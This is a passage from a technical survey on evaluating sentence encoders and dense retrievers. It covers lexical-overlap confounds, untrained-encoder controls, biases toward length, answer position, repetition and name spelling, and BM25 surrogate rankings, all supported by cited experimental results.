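| English and English | 73.7 | 83.5 |
| Spanish and Spanish | 77.3 | 84.1 |
| Spanish and English | 2.8 | 73.2 |
| Arabic and English | 1.8 | 75.2 |

Within one language, matching shared strings alone scored within ten points of the trained vectors. Across languages it was almost useless, because a sentence and its translation have few strings in common. Both columns use the same averaging and ignore word order, so the whole difference comes from training the vectors. An encoder could agree closely with the trained averages because it can also match a sentence to its translation, which is not word matching.

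Averages of random word vectors are a useful extra control. If an encoder's neighbours agree much more with the learned averages than with the random ones, related words must account for part of the agreement.

### Which queries the agreement comes from

An overlap of 0.3 between the two rankings still leaves 70% of the neighbours different. What agreement proves also depends on the queries. Almost any method will find a near-copy of the query, so agreement on a query that has one doesn't distinguish a good encoder from a crude one.

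Suppose an encoder that relies on words has the same first neighbour as the word vectors for 95% of ordinary queries, and an encoder that represents meaning well has it for 90%. Agreement on one of these queries then favours reliance on words by only 95 to 90. Now suppose that every query has a distractor among its candidates, and that the better encoder agrees with the word vectors on only 10% of these queries, while the other still agrees on 95%. Agreement on one of them favours reliance on words by 95 to 10. A random sample consists mostly of ordinary queries, so even a high average overlap may be weak evidence that an encoder relies on words.

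### Agreement without training

The two rankings can also agree for reasons unrelated to what the encoder learned. One reason is that both methods start from the same sentences. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed how strong this effect can be in networks that process images, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. Their measure compares two networks' full tables of image similarities and is 1 when the tables match. For the first layer, two networks with heavily randomised weights scored 0.99, while a trained network and a further-trained version of it scored only 0.95. Images with similar raw pixels remain similar after one layer of almost any network.

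To correct for this, they subtracted the part of each table that the raw inputs could predict:

$$K'=K-\alpha K_0$$

Here K is a network's table of similarities, K₀ is the same table for the raw images, and α is chosen to leave the smallest remainder. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. The correction helped only in the earlier layers. In the last four of eight blocks, neither version of the measure reliably distinguished related trained networks from random ones.

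The same idea applies to sentences. With lexical overlap as K₀, one could subtract its effect from both the encoder's and the word vectors' similarities, then check how much agreement remains. If overlap affects the similarities roughly linearly, any remaining agreement would have to come from something other than repeated words.

An encoder's input vectors can also produce agreement, as InferSent's GloVe vectors may have done, but they don't always fully explain it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that in GPT-2, BERT and Pythia, sharing a word form made internal activations more alike than sharing a meaning did. A comparison with the input vectors indicated that the later activations had not simply inherited this effect. Still, examining only a trained model can't establish whether training or architecture caused it.

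### Untrained encoders as a control

A direct test is to remove the training. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) fed GloVe vectors into three encoders with untrained random weights. The simplest multiplied each word vector by a random matrix, which turned 300 numbers into 4,096, and then pooled the results. The second was an LSTM, and the third was an echo state network, a recurrent network in which the influence of earlier words gradually fades. They trained only a simple classifier on top of the sentence vectors.

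On ten standard tasks, the best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above Skip-Thought. The second comparison is a little unfair to Skip-Thought, which used older word vectors. The table shows two of these tasks and three others that test what a sentence vector contains. The figures are percentages correct, except for SICK, where they are correlations times 100.

| Test | Plain average | Random projection | Echo state network | InferSent | Skip-Thought |
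|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 77.3 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| SICK relatedness | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 85.8 |
| Which word does the sentence contain? | 87.5 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Are two adjacent words swapped? | 50.0 | 49.8 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Are two clauses swapped? | 53.8 | 54.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

The random projection raised the SICK score by more than five points without adding any information to the word vectors, because it gave the classifier more numbers to work with. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing an encoder with random ones of the same size. Training helped most on tasks that depend on word order, but the untrained echo state network detected swapped words better than InferSent did, so an encoder can be sensitive to word order without training.

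These scores depend on a trained classifier, which can pick out whatever part of a vector is useful, whereas a list of neighbours depends on plain cosine. For the random projection, though, the effect on cosine follows from the mathematics. With mean pooling, and W as the random matrix,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}W\mathbf{e}_i=W\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{e}_i\right)$$

so the sentence vector is just the projected average of the word vectors **e**ᵢ. A random projection to 4,096 numbers changes cosines only slightly, typically by 0.02 or less. This encoder would therefore rank candidates in nearly the same order as the plain word-vector ranking, although it has never been through any training. Close agreement with word vectors can't by itself be a sign that training taught an encoder to rely on words.

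When Wieting and Kiela also replaced the trained GloVe vectors with random ones, scores fell by 5.4 points on average, with a loss of 8.6 points on film reviews but only 0.9 on recognising paraphrases. A word that occurs in two sentences has the same vector in both, even if that vector is random, and this is enough to make the sentences look alike. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* later found that random token vectors, after better pooling and some corrections, almost matched vectors taken from BERT on sentence-similarity tests.

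Untrained transformers also link sentences through shared tokens. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, trained a language model on one altered example, such as a sentence with "tall" in place of "taller", and measured which other sentences the change affected. In an untrained RoBERTa-large, the effect spread only to examples that shared tokens with the altered one. In the trained model, it spread mainly to words in which "-er" had the same function, so "taller" affected other comparatives more than it affected "teacher". The trained model scored 0.89 at separating the two uses and the untrained one scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment measured how the effect of training spreads, not cosine similarity, but it shows that this model was sensitive to shared tokens before it learned to group words by function.

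For a list of neighbours, the control amounts to measuring overlap twice. If W is the word-vector ranking,

$$\text{change}=\text{overlap}_k(W,\,M_{\text{trained}})-\text{overlap}_k(W,\,M_{\text{untrained}})$$

A value near zero means that the agreement did not need training. A positive value supports the idea that training brought the encoder closer to the word vectors. A negative value means that training moved it away from them, even if the overlap is still high.

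The result depends on which parts of the encoder are left untrained. Randomising everything tests whether any training was needed, while keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the other layers tests what the encoder added to them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for such controls throughout research on neural networks, also lists partly trained models and models with only one block randomised. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper reproduces the problem with a fully randomised BERT, where a simple classifier could still use the activations to predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper also lists randomly rotating the vectors, but this control is useless for neighbour lists because rotation leaves every cosine unchanged.

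### Wording and meaning in natural text

Even if training did teach the encoder to use the words, using them isn't necessarily a shortcut. Sentences that share many words usually have similar meanings, so an encoder that captured meaning perfectly would still tend to give them high similarities.

The same objection applies to studies that correlate lexical overlap with cosine similarity. He et al. replaced noun compounds in natural sentences and compared the results with the originals. Versions that shared more words had higher cosine similarity, and overlap seemed to be the dominant factor in every type of model they tested, even when random replacements had produced near-nonsense. But two long sentences that differ in one compound share most of their content, so some of that similarity is warranted.

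The confusion is worst in tests on opposites, because natural reversals keep many of the original words. In the material Frias collected, a natural reversal had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original sentence, compared with 0.06 for a full restatement. In a naturally written test set, sentences with opposite meanings therefore share far more of their wording than sentences with the same meaning.

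### Separating the two with a 2×2 design

Frias's solution was to write four versions of each original sentence, so that every combination of meaning and overlap occurs. An invented example shows the idea for the sentence "Stop the trial if any patient reports chest pain", with Jaccard indices in brackets:

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Halt the trial if any patient reports chest pain. (0.80) | A single complaint of angina ends the study. (0.06) |
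| Opposite meaning | Continue the trial if any patient reports chest pain. (0.80) | Angina alone is no reason to end the study. (0.06) |

The 80 pairs came from ten original sentences for each of two tasks. One task is about whether two hypotheses are distinct, and the other is about whether a constraint survives rewriting. Frias ran the pairs through nine encoder configurations, based on seven models, which gives 18 combinations of configuration and task.

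The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning has a higher cosine similarity than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. If S is the set of pairs with the same meaning and O the set with opposite meanings,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|S|\,|O|}\sum_{s\in S}\sum_{o\in O}\mathbb{1}\big[\cos(s)>\cos(o)\big]$$

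with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every comparison comes out right, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every comparison comes out the wrong way round.

Frias first imitated a naturally written test by comparing only the high-overlap opposites with the low-overlap restatements, ten pairs of each, for 100 comparisons. In 13 of the 18 combinations the AUROC was 0.000, meaning the encoder placed the opposite closer in all 100 comparisons. The AUROC never exceeded 0.040 in any combination. On its own, this result suggests that encoders treat sentences with opposite meanings as more similar than sentences with the same meaning.

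Comparing pairs only at the same level of overlap gave a very different picture:

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same or opposite meaning, wording as in natural text | 0.000–0.040 |
| Same or opposite meaning, overlap balanced | 0.440–0.815 |
| High or low overlap, meaning balanced | 0.975–1.000 |

With overlap balanced, some configurations scored at chance and others clearly above it, with medians of 0.74 and 0.73 on the two tasks. Frias also looked at only the high-overlap versions, where a total reversal competes with an equally close paraphrase. Two encoders, BGE and mxbai, scored between 0.79 and 0.90 on these versions. The change in meaning does affect their cosine, but much less than a complete change of wording does.

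The near-perfect scores for overlap are partly due to the design, because the high- and low-overlap versions differed by about 0.65 in Jaccard index. When Frias compared pairs whose overlap differed by only 0.08 to 0.16, the AUROC for overlap ranged from 0.62 to 0.93, with medians of 0.72 and 0.74, almost the same as the medians for meaning. A reversal thus affected cosine similarity about as much as a small difference in wording did, so the result is less dramatic than the contrast between 0.98 and 0.44 suggests.

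The confound also affected another result. In all 180 cases (20 original sentences in each of nine configurations), a full restatement moved the vector farther than a natural reversal did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. Frias first took this for a main finding, then withdrew it because the restatements also changed far more words. In 29 of 36 comparisons with matched overlap, the reversal moved the vector more.

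The study has only ten pairs in each cell, so most of the individual results for meaning are compatible with chance. A single language model wrote the pairs, mainly as short software or clinical instructions, and one person labelled them. The nine configurations are not independent, since two of the seven models appear twice with different settings. The complete reversal between the two designs is too large for sample size to explain, but the ranking of individual encoders may not hold on other text.

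### How a cosine can follow words and still contain meaning

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, give a formula that explains this pattern. They criticise researchers who use the distance between vectors as a direct measure of a concept such as novelty, when a large distance may reflect only a change of vocabulary. Suppose that a sentence vector consists of two separate parts, **c** for the property of interest and **z** for everything else, such as topic and style. The cosine similarity of two sentences is then

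$$\cos=\frac{\mathbf{c}_1\cdot\mathbf{c}_2+\mathbf{z}_1\cdot\mathbf{z}_2}{\sqrt{|\mathbf{c}_1|^2+|\mathbf{z}_1|^2}\;\sqrt{|\mathbf{c}_2|^2+|\mathbf{z}_2|^2}}$$

Let **c** stand for meaning and **z** for wording, with lengths of 1 and 3. Opposite meanings point in opposite directions, and completely different wordings are at right angles. The possible scores are:

| | Same wording | Different wording |
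|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Opposite meaning | 0.8 | −0.1 |

This imaginary encoder represents meaning perfectly, and in each column it scores the sentence with the same meaning higher than the reversal. But it gives 0.8 to a reversal in the same words and 0.1 to a restatement in new words, so a test that compares only those two kinds of sentence would give it an AUROC of 0.

A neighbour list involves that comparison, because candidates with all degrees of overlap compete in one ranking. The naturally written test is therefore a fair guide to which sentence will come first, and this encoder meets the definition of having a shortcut. Having a shortcut doesn't mean it has learned nothing about meaning. Li and colleagues recommend testing for discriminant validity, as the 2×2 design does, by checking that a measure responds to the intended property and not to others that usually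 accompany it.

### A larger test with matched overlap

Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, tested encoders on sentences that differ mainly in word order. The test used 900 English pairs from a version of PAWS, balanced so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had almost exactly the same lexical overlap. Most encoders built for sentence similarity scored an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best of 19 reached 0.70. Size didn't help much, since E5-Mistral-7B, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.61.

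On pairs of questions from a website, also matched for overlap, three ordinary encoders did far better, with scores of 0.81 to 0.83. Matching the amount of overlap doesn't control which words differ. Two questions may share most of their words and still ask about different things, and the few words that differ show this. PAWS pairs use nearly the same words in a different order, so a word-based method has little to use. This difference may also explain why BGE did much better on Frias's reversals, which could change a word, than BGE models did on PAWS.

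Deng also trained three encoders on PAWS, and their scores rose to between 0.87 and 0.93. But their scores on the question pairs fell to between 0.69 and 0.74, and their correlation with human ratings on a general similarity test dropped from almost 0.9 to about 0.6. Reducing the encoders' dependence on shared words made them worse at judging ordinary similarity, as one would expect if shared words are usually good evidence of it.

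Deng's results also limit what a neighbour list can show about a large language model. When models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 encoded the two sentences separately, cosine similarity was close to chance at recognising paraphrases. When a model processed both sentences together, a simple classifier applied to its last token's vector scored 0.90 to 0.96 for models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Replacing one sentence in each pair with an unrelated one reduced the score to chance, so the classifier was responding to the relation between the two. Close agreement with averaged word vectors therefore describes a model's sentence vectors and how they are compared, and the model may still be able to distinguish a paraphrase from a reversal.

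### When the rankings disagree

Low agreement with the word-vector ranking doesn't show that an encoder understands sentences either. An encoder that ranked candidates at random would have almost no neighbours in common with the word vectors, and its neighbours would be worthless. In Lin and Smith's paraphrase search, some of the encoders with the most unusual neighbours did worst.

BERT without further training had the same weakness on human similarity ratings. *An Unsupervised Sentence Embedding Method by Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) reports an average correlation over seven test sets of 0.55 for BERT's averaged token vectors and 0.61 for averaged GloVe vectors. The gap was much wider on STS 2012, where BERT scored 0.39 and GloVe 0.55. BERT was ahead only on SICK, by 0.58 to 0.54. BERT's token vectors depend on context and word order, so its rankings could differ from those of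 word vectors in ways that reflect real information about the sentence. For plain cosine similarity, most of that difference was a disadvantage until contrastive training made better use of it.

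## Length, position, repetition and name spelling

An encoder may also favour texts that are short, put the matching part first, repeat a name, or spell it as in the query. These preferences matter most in retrievers (encoders trained to match a question with passages that answer it), because passages vary more in length and layout than single sentences. Averaged word vectors share some of these preferences, so agreement between the two rankings is hard to interpret.

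### What averaging does with each feature

Suppose that every word vector has length 1 and that different words are at right angles. If a query has m distinct words, a candidate has n, and they share s, the cosine formula becomes

$$\cos=\frac{s}{\sqrt{m\,n}}$$

A four-word query that shares three words with a six-word sentence gets a score of 0.61. Adding 18 unrelated words to the sentence lowers the score to 0.31, although the same three words still match. Averaging therefore favours short texts, because extra words dilute a match.

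Lengthening a text dilutes its averaged word vector only if it adds different content. Repeating the text in full leaves the average unchanged, so if an encoder's score changes when a text is doubled, dilution can't be the reason. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) used such repeated texts to teach a small encoder that a text and its longer copy mean the same. The encoder's average score on tasks outside its training rose from 0.126 to 0.182. Most of the gain remained when the texts were at most 64 tokens long, so it didn't depend on long texts.

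Repeating a query word raises a candidate's score, the opposite effect to dilution. For "Where was Maher born?", with "Maher" and "born" as the content words, a candidate with both words and four unrelated ones scores 0.58. Replacing two of the unrelated words with more mentions of "Maher" raises the score to 0.82. A text containing only "Maher" scores 0.71, higher than the first candidate, even though that candidate also contains "born".

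Averaging word vectors usually favours exact spelling too. "Seyhun" and "Seyhoun" are separate entries in a table of word vectors, and a rare spelling may have no vector. A word's position does not affect the average, so the word-vector ranking cannot share or explain any preference the encoder has for early text.

### A control ranking for each preference

A more direct control ranks the candidates by the suspected feature alone. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, define a simple feature for each of the four preferences, and these can serve as control rankings:

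| Preference | Do averaged word vectors share it? | Control ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Short texts | Yes, through dilution | Number of tokens, fewest first |
| Early match | No | Where the answer starts, as a share of the text's length |
| Repetition | Yes | Average count of the query's words, or count of its main name |
| Exact spelling | Usually | Jaccard index with the query, or presence of the name exactly as spelled |

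The ranking by length is the same for every query, so an encoder that follows it will return the same short texts each time. Ranking by position requires knowing where the match is, which usually takes labels. Ranking by counts of a name produces many ties, so the comparison needs a version of RBO that handles them.

The features also affect one another. A long text has more room to repeat a name, so a ranking by count tends to place long texts higher. An encoder that favours both repetition and brevity could show little agreement with either control. Comparing candidates of similar length helps, but a cleaner test uses pairs of texts that differ in only one feature.

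### Building the pairs

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues built such pairs in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), after examining 60 search failures with a method that divides a similarity score among the tokens. The document was long in 33 of these failures, and the retriever had relied on exact wording in 11.

They used Re-DocRED, a dataset of Wikipedia articles with facts marked as triples, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). A template turned each fact into a question with the last item as the answer, such as "Where was Albert Einstein educated?" They kept only questions for which a single sentence in the article contained both the name and the answer. They could then move this sentence, surround it with other sentences from the article, or change the spelling of the name.

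Each test used 250 questions, each with two documents. The first document had more of the feature under test, and in the four tests below both contained the answer:

| Test | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | The evidence sentence alone | The same sentence followed by the rest of the article |
| Position | The evidence sentence first | The same sentence last |
| Repetition | The evidence sentence and two sentences that repeat the name | The evidence sentence and two sentences without the name |
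| Spelling | The name as the question spells it | Another form of the name |

The sentences from the rest of the article mentioned neither the name nor the answer, so they could not add a second match.

For each question, Fayyaz and colleagues subtracted the second document's score from the first's, then applied a paired t-test to the differences:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here d̄ is the mean difference, s_d is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is 250. A positive t means that the retriever scored the first document higher on average. Values above 1.97 are statistically significant.

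### What the retrievers preferred

All six main retrievers, released between 2021 and 2023, gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, had the evidence earlier, repeated the name or matched the question's spelling of it. In the spelling test, the question used the shortest form of a name, such as "NYC", and the document used either that form or the longest one, such as "New York City". The t-value was +14.37 for Contriever after training on search data and +16.62 for Dragon+. Dividing these by √250 gives average score differences of 0.9 and 1.05 standard deviations of the differences, which are large effects. The other four retrievers had t-values between about 13 and 17.

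Fayyaz and colleagues also compared a document that contained the answer with one that contained the name but not the answer. Dragon+ and a related model were best at ranking the document with the answer higher, while Contriever without search training tended to rank it lower. The answer often had less effect than the irrelevant features.

Goyal and colleagues repeated the four tests with 200 pairs each, on five of the same retrievers plus ColBERTv2, which keeps a vector for every token. The table gives the average absolute t-value and that average divided by √200. The t-value for spelling is calculated from their overall average of 8.72. The last column gives the average absolute rank correlation between the retrievers' scores and the corresponding control feature.

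| Preference | Average t | In standard deviations | Correlation with the control feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 15.57 | 1.10 | 0.36 |
| Spelling | about 8.9 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Position | 5.28 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Repetition | 5.17 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Brevity had the largest t-value, but scores correlated more strongly with word overlap than with length. When a language model reworded the questions, the average t fell from 8.72 to 4.02, yet the correlation with repetition more than doubled and the correlation with position more than quadrupled. Goyal and colleagues explain that rewording made the scores noisier, which lowers t even if the retriever is just as sensitive to the feature.

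Some of these preferences are reasonable for a list of similar sentences. A sentence that only answers the question is closer to it than an article that also covers other matters. The original tests used dot products instead of cosine similarity, so the sizes of the effects may differ in a neighbour list.

### All the preferences at once

In the last test, Fayyaz and colleagues compared a document that matched several preferences but lacked the answer with one that contained the answer. The first gave the name twice, followed by a sentence that used it again. The second had the evidence sentence in the middle, with the same four unrelated sentences before and after it.

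| Retriever | Chose the document with the answer |
|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% |
| RetroMAE | 0.4% |
| Contriever, trained on search data | 0.8% |
| Dragon-RoBERTa | 0.8% |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% |

The best result was 20 correct choices out of 250. ReasonIR-8B, a 2025 model with 8 billion parameters, hardly improved on the much smaller ColBERTv2.

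Averaged word vectors would probably do no better. In one example, the question is who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The document without the answer contains the title three times and the statement that the game "received mixed reviews upon its release". Under the simple assumptions used above, and without stop words, this document scores 0.81. The evidence sentence alone scores 0.40, or 0.53 if "published" counts as a full match for "publisher", and including the eight unrelated sentences would lower this further. If a retriever agreed with the word vectors on this pair, that would therefore not show whether its choice depended on the name, its repetition or the document's length.

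Choosing the document without the answer is clearly a mistake in a search for the game's publisher. It is easier to defend as a judgement of similarity, because that document is entirely about the game and most of the other is about a town in Nigeria.

Retrievers can also score a passage higher because it contains an answer the model already favours. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) tested eight retrievers, including recent Qwen3 models, with passages that contained different answers. The more strongly a model favoured one answer beforehand, the more its scores shifted towards passages with that answer. None of the four control rankings would detect this bias. Averaged word vectors might share it, because a question's words and its best-known answer often occur together in text.

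### Length among unrelated texts

Longer texts can score higher. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, kept only the opening words of each, and measured the average cosine similarity between comments. As the number of words kept increased from 10 to 150, the average rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, which wasn't trained for sentence similarity, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, a sentence encoder. With a third model, all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

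This is consistent with the preference for brevity. In the tests by Fayyaz and colleagues, extra text diluted a particular match. Most pairs of Reddit comments have no such match, and longer comments lie closer to a direction that all the vectors share. Plain averages of word vectors behave the same way. In the earlier example of a common direction, two unrelated texts of n words have a similarity of n/(n + 3), which rises from 0.77 at ten words to 0.98 at 150. A control for length should therefore try both shortest first and longest first.

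Averaged word vectors also contain information about sentence length. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained a classifier to sort averaged word2vec vectors into eight ranges of sentence length. It got 45% to 65% right, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common range. The main clue was probably the averaged vector's norm, which shrinks as a sentence gets longer because differences between words partly cancel out. Cosine similarity ignores the norm, so a neighbour list ranked by it can't use this clue.

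Liu and Shu also devised a control that could work for neighbour lists. An earlier study found that comments by conservatives became more alike after 2022, relative to their previous trend, while comments by liberals changed much less. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which removed any link to its author, topic and date. The replacements still reproduced 81% of the difference between the groups. For a neighbour list, one could replace each neighbour with a random candidate of the same length and see how much the average similarity to the query falls. If it falls only slightly, length accounts for much of the neighbours' similarity.

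### Where the answer appears

Although word-based methods can't explain a preference for early text, they can help rule out another explanation. Questions with late answers might simply be harder. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) grouped about 93,000 questions by where the answer began in a short passage and tested how well each method found the passage. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give more credit for a higher rank within the top ten:

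| Method | Answer in the first 100 characters | Answer after 500 characters |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 76.6 | 79.5 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 85.2 | 71.1 |
| BGE-M3 | 84.5 | 74.6 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 93.0 | 90.7 |

BM25, which ignores word order, did slightly better on passages where the answer came late. Those passages were therefore no harder to find by their words, so something else must have caused the drop for most encoders.

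Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PosIR*, tested ten newer encoders on longer documents, grouped by length so that its effect could not pass for an effect of position. They used the position sensitivity index (PSI), which compares the lowest and highest scores across positions:

$$\text{PSI}=1-\frac{\text{lowest score}}{\text{highest score}}$$

A PSI of 0 means that position makes no difference. The average PSI rose from 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens to 0.41 for those of 1,536 to 2,048 tokens. Most encoders did better on early text, but NV-Embed-v2 did better on late text and had a PSI of 0.81 on the longest documents, despite its steady results on short passages. The index doesn't show which position a model does better on, and it can be low because a model does badly at every position.

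### Is the preference learned or built in?

*Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) attributes some encoders' neglect of later text to attention, the mechanism by which tokens take in information from one another. These encoders use the opening marker's vector to represent the whole text. Training could also teach a model to attend to early text, if the answers are usually there.

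Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested this by changing the training data. They divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had a language model write questions that only one part could answer. They kept a question only if three other models, which read a question and a text together, all clearly favoured the intended part. About 481,000 of 2.9 million questions passed.

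Yu and colleagues then trained eight pretrained models on four sets of about 41,000 questions, with the answers early, in the middle, late or spread evenly in the documents. The sets had the same mix of document lengths. The models differed in design, and one had no explicit information about token positions.

In all eight, the preferred position followed the training data. After training on early answers, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 when the answer was in the first 100 characters and 0.407 when it came after 500. After training on late answers, the scores were 0.415 and 0.702. The table gives the PSI for five of the models on the same short passages:

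| Model | Early answers | Middle answers | Late answers | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| Longformer-base | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

Across this and two other tests, training on an even set reduced the PSI by 56% to 87% compared with the worst of the uneven sets, with little loss of accuracy. On the short passages, five of the eight models had their best average score after this training, and the other three came within 0.007 of theirs.

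Early and late parts of an article also differ in content, so Yu and colleagues moved the same evidence to different places within a document. For two models trained on uneven data, position accounted for 67% to 98% of the variation in average scores between these arrangements. After training on even data, position accounted for at most about 2%.

Some tendencies existed before this training. Removing the last third of a document changed Qwen3-0.6B's vector far more than removing either of the other thirds, probably in part because the model uses the last token's vector. Training on documents with answers near the start reversed this. Even after such training, GPT-2-medium's cosine similarity between question and document was highest when the evidence was at the very end, although its search results followed the training data. Model design therefore has some influence, but in these experiments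 the data largely determined which position a retriever favoured.

A preference for early text can also help. On FEVER, a standard search test whose evidence is mostly near the start of documents, the models averaged 0.491 after training on early answers and 0.357 after training on answers spread evenly through the text. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, training on evenly spread answers gave better results, with 0.393 against 0.351.

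## Finding out why a model ranks a sentence highly

Close agreement with a control ranking, such as one based on shared words or length, doesn't show why a model ranks a sentence highly. Other methods look for the cause more directly by fitting an interpretable ranking to the model's list, dividing a similarity score among the words, or changing a word to see whether the sentence's rank changes.

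### A BM25 query that reproduces the model's list

A surrogate ranking is a ranking by a simple, readable method, fitted to imitate a trained model's ranking. The word-vector ranking is not a surrogate, because nobody adjusts it to match the encoder. *Explain like I am BM25* (Llordes, Ganguly and colleagues, 2023) describes a surrogate for neural search models. The method keeps BM25's word-matching formula and changes the query. A program looks for a set of words, called an equivalent query, that makes BM25 return the same ten passages as the neural model does for the original question, ideally in the same order.

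Trying every set of words would take far too long, so the program searches step by step:

1. It collects the words in the neural model's top ten passages. Only these words can enter the query.
2. It starts from an empty query and creates up to 30 variants, each by adding or removing one word. The choice is random, but informative words are more likely to enter and less likely to leave.
3. It runs each variant through BM25 and measures how well the top ten agrees with the neural model's, using rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives the top places more weight.
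4. It takes the best query that it hasn't yet expanded, which may be an earlier one, and creates variants of that.
5. It stops at a depth of ten changes, or when no queries are left to expand, and returns the best query found.

The table gives the average RBO for two of the five neural models. ANCE is the closest to a sentence encoder because it turns each text into one vector, while MonoT5 processes the question and the passage together.

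| Query given to BM25 | ANCE | MonoT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Question plus words from BM25's own top results | 0.075 | 0.097 |
| Simpler search that never goes back to an earlier query | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Full search | 0.497 | 0.519 |

Across all five models, RBO was between 0.095 and 0.117 with the original question and rose to between 0.489 and 0.519 with the equivalent query. For ANCE, the average Jaccard index of the two top tens rose from 0.15 to 0.50, which is equivalent to going from two or three shared passages to six or seven.

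One question was about the most popular food in Switzerland. For MonoT5, the search returned the word stems "dish", "food", "includ", "serv", "switzerland" and "vacherin". For another model, it returned "appenzel", "food", "german", "meat", "neighbor" and "popular". Vacherin and Appenzeller are Swiss cheeses, and Llordes and colleagues interpreted the two queries as revealing the different concepts that the models used.

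The RBO scores need careful interpretation. For a question about durable medical equipment, the equivalent query returned the same ten passages as MonoT5 in a different order, yet the paper reports an RBO of only 0.21. At p = 0.9, the usual estimate would give any two such lists at least 0.39, because depths from ten onwards have 39% of the weight. Llordes and colleagues must have used a lower p or left out everything below tenth place. If they left it out at p = 0.9, a perfect match would score only 0.65, so an average of 0.52 would be a better fit than it looks.

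### What a good fit leaves open

The equivalent query does not by itself show which words the model used, because the query's words came from the model's own results. Suppose a model finds passages about Swiss food and puts the shortest first. If several of the short passages happen to mention vacherin, the search will probably pick "vacherin", although the word had no effect on the ranking.

The search can also choose from a very large number of queries. If ten passages contain 300 different words between them, there are about 20 billion possible five-word queries, and the program needs only one that ranks the ten passages in roughly the right order. Several quite different queries may do this equally well. The simpler search in the table chose from the same words and reached an RBO of only 0.22, so the fit depends heavily on how thoroughly the program searches.

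Llordes and colleagues measured the fit on the same ten passages they had used to guide the search. A stricter test would fit the query on half of the candidates and check whether it also orders the other half correctly. Another would run the search on ten passages drawn at random from the model's top 100. If BM25 could reproduce that list almost as well, an RBO of 0.5 would be weak evidence about the model.

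They also showed that BM25 finds more relevant passages with the equivalent query than with the original. When the target was ANCE, BM25's score on a standard measure of search quality rose from 0.46 to 0.60, compared with 0.65 for ANCE. But the equivalent query was chosen to reproduce ANCE's better list, so we would expect some improvement whatever the reason for ANCE's rankings. The result still shows that a few words can describe much of the list.

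### A retriever trained to imitate BM25

A surrogate is a simple method that imitates a neural model. In *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval*, Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021) instead trained a neural retriever to imitate BM25. They ran BM25 with 37 million Wikipedia sentences as queries. For each query, they treated the ten highest-ranked passages as correct answers and five from the bottom of the results as wrong ones, then used these examples to train the retriever contrastively. They trained a second version on 65 million machine-written questions. Both versions have the same design as DPR, a widely used BERT-based retriever trained on questions and passages that answer them.

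The table gives each retriever's RBO with BM25 at p = 0.9 on three sets of questions:

| Retriever | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.104 | 0.078 | 0.170 |
| Imitator trained on Wikipedia sentences | 0.508 | 0.452 | 0.505 |
| Imitator trained on generated questions | 0.603 | 0.478 | 0.527 |

A retriever trained only on BM25's results had an RBO of about 0.5 to 0.6 with BM25, so one that scores 0.5 without such training would be remarkably close to word matching. These figures also show that DPR's design can learn to match words when trained to, so DPR's low agreement with BM25 is not a limit of its design.

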